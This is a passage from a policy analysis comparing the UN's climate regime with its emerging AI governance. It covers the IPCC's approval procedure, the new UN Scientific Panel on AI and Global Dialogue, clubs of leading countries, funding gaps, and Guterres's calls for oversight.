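The arithmetic is almost identical. In this example, nine careful developers remove about four fifths of the risk even though the tenth does nothing, contrary to the common claim that a single reckless developer could undo everyone else's caution. The tenth would cancel that reduction only if it responded by raising its own risk nearly ninefold, to about 8.7%, which would bring the total back to 9.6%.

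Economists have estimated the size of the reaction for emissions. Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere when some countries cut theirs, for instance because factories move abroad or because lower demand makes oil cheaper for other countries. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies in 2014 and found that leakage cancelled 14% of the cuts on average, with most estimates between 5 and 25%. At 14%, the nine countries in the example would still lower total emissions by about 70%, compared with 81% without leakage. These estimates come from economic models, but studies of the EU's actual carbon market have generally found little leakage, partly because the EU shielded its heavy industry.

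Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Developers do seem to watch one another. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But that would be a reaction to a rival's carelessness, whereas the example depends on how a holdout reacts to other developers' restraint. The holdout might speed up because it could now take the lead. It might also relax because nobody is about to overtake it, or advance more slowly because it has fewer new ideas from the leaders to copy.

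Guterres's remark in September 2026, reported by Global Issues, that isolated voluntary pauses will not work is therefore too strong as a general rule. It would be right if the holdouts' reaction cancelled most of the benefit, which is possible but unproven. His argument is better over the long run. A yearly risk of 1.9% adds up to about 44% over 30 years, and more than half of that risk comes from the tenth developer. Partial restraint gains time, as partial cuts in emissions do, but the danger keeps accumulating until the last large participant joins.

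### All countries or a few?

The G20 members, excluding the African Union, produce 76% of the world's emissions, according to UNEP. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, said at the July briefing that the United States alone has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. A reporter there put the combined share of the United States and China at about 90%. Both computing figures measure where the computers are, which is only a rough guide to where the danger lies. The underlying data are also incomplete. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found similar shares in 2025 using a dataset that they estimated covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

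American refusal to cooperate is a setback for the climate regime but a greater obstacle to governing AI. The United States emits a little over a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases, so a climate agreement without it can still cover most emissions. UNEP's 2025 report estimated that the US exit would add only about 0.1°C to projected warming. An agreement on advanced AI without the United States would leave out the country that matters most, because it has most of the computing power.

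It also means that very few governments would be enough to start. A deal between the United States and China would be quicker to negotiate than one among 193 states, and easier to check, because the largest computing clusters are few and hard to hide. The Cold War agreements that Guterres praised at Davos were mostly of this kind. A joint announcement on climate by the two countries in 2014 also helped make the Paris Agreement possible. In September 2026, Slodkowski reported, Washington and Beijing were planning talks between lower-level officials on the risks of AI.

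A small group can also put pressure on those outside it. The economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2015 that voluntary climate agreements tend to produce very little action, but that a club of countries could hold together if it charged a modest tariff on imports from non-members. An AI club could apply more pressure, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other places control the hardest steps in making advanced chips. Members could refuse to sell those chips to buyers that didn't accept the club's safety rules. This pressure will weaken as other countries learn to make advanced chips and as developers need fewer of them to build equally capable AI.

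The main reason to include every country is that AI can harm any of them. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, said at the July briefing that action has to be international because the misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks, crosses borders. An AI agent can disable the banking system of a country that has no large data centre. Bengio also expects the gap between "the haves and the have-nots" to grow as the technology improves, and a pact between the two leading powers would give neither much reason to close it.

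Climate talks provide some evidence that wide membership can change what an agreement aims at. Small island states, whose emissions are negligible, campaigned for years to get a 1.5°C target into the Paris Agreement, when the large emitters would probably have settled for 2°C. The islands got the target but could not make the large emitters meet it. The same would probably be true of a universal forum on AI, where countries that bear the risk could demand stricter aims but only those with the computing power could carry them out.

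Guterres has come close to accepting this order of events. In an interview on 17 September 2026, he called AI "a universal problem" but asked the countries with the greatest capacity to move first, according to the Associated Press' *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026). He wanted them to exchange information and help create "what ideally would be a multilateral mechanism". These countries may stop there, however, once they have protected themselves from each other's accidents and have little left to gain from including others.

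## What the UN took from the climate model for AI

For AI, the UN copied the scientific part of the climate regime but left out nearly everything that governments have built on it. By December 2026, the UN had an expert panel and a yearly meeting on AI, but no AI treaty, targets or established fund. It also changed the scientific part by giving governments much less say over the Scientific Panel's reports than they have over the IPCC's.

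### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments first decide whether to produce a report and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership, the Bureau, chooses the authors. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the authors write a first draft from existing literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work, and outside experts comment on it. Governments and experts then review a second draft, along with a first draft of the summary for policymakers. The authors must consider every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

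Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for a week, and approve the summary line by line. Kari De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, draws on sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022. If delegates can't agree on a sentence, the chair may send them to an informal "huddle" in the corridor or to a contact group, which can meet for days. If they still disagree, they can record the dispute or delete the sentence. They accept the long chapters behind the summary without editing them. A full cycle, with reports on the physical science, the impacts and the ways to cut emissions, takes six to seven years.

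This procedure makes governments partly responsible for the findings. A delegate who has approved a sentence about the causes of warming cannot easily dispute it in treaty talks. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, gave an example in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the current IPCC dispute. When countries reviewed their progress under the Paris Agreement in 2023, IPCC authors joined the discussions and pushed back on some countries' arguments.

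But governments that approve a report do not always accept it. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated for the record that it was not endorsing all the findings. At the climate talks later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

Approval also leads to bargaining. In 2014 governments fought over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income, and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both were relevant to the coming Paris negotiations. Authors complained afterwards that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. But authors have some power too. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from another report, its authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day. De Pryck adds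 that most government comments make the summary clearer.

The larger problem at present is delay. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and more than three years later governments had still not agreed when to publish its three main reports. In earlier cycles they never needed more than one year and 11 months. The dispute is about the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in November 2028 and is meant to guide the next national plans. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables left after talks in Addis Ababa in October. Under two of them, all three reports would be ready before the stocktake ends. Under the third, the report on cutting emissions would be too late, and under the fourth, both that report and the one on impacts would be too late.

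India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued most loudly for later dates, saying that developing countries need more time to publish research and review drafts. Small island states and several European governments reply that late reports would deprive the stocktake of the science it needs. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate. The same delay would help a Kenyan researcher who has yet to publish and also suit an oil exporter.

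The Addis Ababa meeting ended without a timetable or a budget, during what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting calls a "serious funding crisis". Governments resumed the talks online and agreed on a budget for 2027 on 4 December, but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that all the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments decided by the end of 2026. If Skea was right, the countries that wanted later dates have largely got them, even though they did not persuade the other governments.

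### From an advisory body to a panel

In October 2023 Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which he had announced to the General Assembly the month before. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. One reason was that most countries had no part in existing efforts. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that took part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. The advisers said that governments might need a body with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious, but they did not propose an international AI agency.

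Member states accepted both recommendations that same month, September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact. They settled the details almost a year later, on 26 August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research and publish one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects.

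Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Guterres proposed a list of 40. The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote in August, but it demanded a recorded vote when the list reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

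The American delegate called the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The complaint is strange because neither body can regulate anything, though a government might reasonably fear that they are a first step toward regulation. Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom urged the experts to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

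The experts released their preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and took it to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discussed AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety and human rights. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, Guterres named four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

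The Geneva meeting was a discussion rather than a negotiation. Under the resolution, the two co-chairs of each Dialogue summarize what people said. The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate because its co-chairs must also consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI.

### A panel without a plenary

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before becoming a research fellow at an American think tank. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that a scientific body like the UN's AI panel depends on a fragile balance, because its findings lose scientific credibility if governments interfere too much, but governments may find them irrelevant if they are shut out entirely. Governments have a large role in the IPCC but a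 small one in the AI panel.

| | IPCC | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A cycle of reports every six to seven years | A report every year, with briefs in between |
| Role of governments | Agree the outline, comment on drafts, approve the summary line by line | Appoint the experts and hear updates from the co-chairs; no approval of the text |
| Rules of procedure | Decided by a plenary of all member governments | Mostly left open by the resolution |
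| Independence from industry | Conflict-of-interest rules; authors have included oil company employees | Conflict-of-interest rules; four of the 40 experts hold primary posts at large US technology firms |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Governments argued over this arrangement. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. Given the American vote in February, limiting that influence was probably the better choice. The United States could have delayed the first report indefinitely in a plenary that worked by consensus, as the IPCC's does. But no government has endorsed the findings, so any government can easily dismiss them.

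Governments also have cruder forms of influence. The Scientific Panel relies on voluntary contributions and whatever support the UN can spare from existing resources. Its first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation, according to Fudan University. When the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027, it may decide whether to continue the panel. The experts' terms run until February 2029.

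Without a plenary, the experts can work far faster than the IPCC. Maria Ressa said at the July briefing that they had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. Its figures ran only to May, which she said already felt like a while ago in this field. Their brief on the Hugging Face break-in came out about two months after the event. The IPCC's cycle of six or seven years would be useless for AI. But six weeks left no time for anything like the IPCC's two rounds of outside review, and Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The experts can partly make up for this by correcting errors in the next year's report.

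The scientists still faced pressure to compromise even though governments were excluded. Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center", and she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her description would also fit an IPCC summary, but the compromises in this report were between scientists, none of whom was protecting a national position in a treaty.

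Oweke doubts that the experts can be fully protected from the influence of large technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The four industry members out of 40 cannot impose a conclusion, but they might soften one because the group works by agreement. The group's reliance on industry for evidence is probably a bigger problem. Climate scientists can check one another's work with public satellites and weather stations, but private companies built the vast majority of the significant AI models of 2025 and largely decide what outsiders learn about them. Removing the four industry members would not change this, and the group would lose some of the people with inside knowledge of these systems.

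In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) sees industry's influence in the report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the second in its AI Act. The Scientific Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention objectives or designers. Salvaggio thinks this wording treats AI as an agent in its own right, which suits companies that want to avoid responsibility for what they build. He expects policymakers to carry the omission into law.

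Salvaggio is right about the wording, but it is doubtful that the wording matters much in practice. The definition in the EU's AI Act does not say that people set the objectives either, yet the act imposes duties on the companies that provide AI systems. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the report calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm. Government approval would not necessarily have helped. De Pryck describes a similar complaint about the IPCC, whose negotiated summaries tend to avoid implicating particular actors or sectors.

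The two bodies follow the same rule against making recommendations. At the July briefing, a reporter asked why the experts had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Yoshua Bengio answered that recommendations would make their work "very politicized" and spoil their ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Their reasoning is sound as long as somebody else makes the decisions. Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but the Global Dialogue there had no power to prescribe.

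### What the UN left out

Anyone can compare an IPCC finding about emissions with the Paris Agreement's temperature goal and each country's own plan. No one can do the same with the Scientific Panel's findings yet, because governments have not agreed on a goal for AI or made national pledges towards one, and they don't have to report anything to the Global Dialogue.

A single numerical goal would be hard to choose, since AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Regular reporting would be easier, because governments could disclose serious incidents and the tests they require before a company releases a model. Guterres asked for something close to this at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. He said greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral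 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Funding is the other large gap. Under the climate convention, developed countries must help developing ones pay for climate action, and in 2024 they agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. For AI, Guterres has proposed a voluntary Global Fund to help poorer countries acquire skills, data and computing power. In February 2026 he set its target at $3 billion. In July, Fudan University still listed how to finance and run the fund among the questions needing study.

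Guterres promised on 1 July that he would "soon" set out proposals on building capacity, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Participants in Bridgetown suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies share regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. The summit's closing declaration urged, but did not require, governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity.

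Poorer countries may find it harder to raise money for AI than for climate. Rich countries caused most of the warming so far, which gives others a claim on them, but AI has no comparable history of damage. An argument based on safety might work better, because a government that cannot test a model has to trust the company that made it or another government's judgment. At the Global Dialogue, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research studio in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

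### Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council he wanted governments to use the two new bodies to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". He said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", and that the same standard must apply to AI.

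These requests go well beyond the climate regime. Technical experts review the reports that countries submit under the Paris Agreement, but they do not inspect companies. The agreement places duties on states and leaves each to deal with its own polluters. In the three industries Guterres named, a company must get its airliner certified, its drug approved or its reactor licensed by a regulator before anyone may use it.

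National authorities do most of that work. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise safety, but it does not certify aircraft, and the International Atomic Energy Agency leaves each country to license its own reactors. Medicine has no world regulator. Guterres's examples therefore support strong national regulators working to shared standards more than a global AI authority, so they should be harder for Washington to dismiss as central control. He had made a similar point in Geneva in July. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes him as saying that if countries align on testing, measuring risk and assigning responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". A country with few experts of its own could then rely on a certificate from elsewhere, as many already do with aircraft.

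The comparison is weakest on testing. Aviation regulators know how much load a wing must bear, and medical regulators know how to judge a drug trial. AI has no tests of similar reliability, so a certificate might prove very little. The Scientific Panel could help by assessing which testing methods work, but it could not recommend one as the standard. Some other body would have to adopt a standard.

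Guterres's timetable is also tight. In Bridgetown, the day before he addressed the Security Council, he asked governments to develop the framework within a year. Governments negotiated the climate convention in about 15 months, so a year is conceivable, but they had first created a committee to negotiate it, and no such committee exists for AI. The nearest equivalents are the consultation planned around the New York session in May and the later review of the Global Digital Compact, both of which Guterres's successor will have to manage.

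The only legally binding instrument Guterres called for in the Security Council was one on lethal autonomous weapons, which are outside the mandate of both new bodies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said in the same debate that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Fu also warned against "erecting technological barriers" and stretching the idea of national security, so China may want fewer limits on its access to technology in return for its support. The United States objected even to a panel that makes no recommendations, and will probably resist common baselines and verification at least as strongly.
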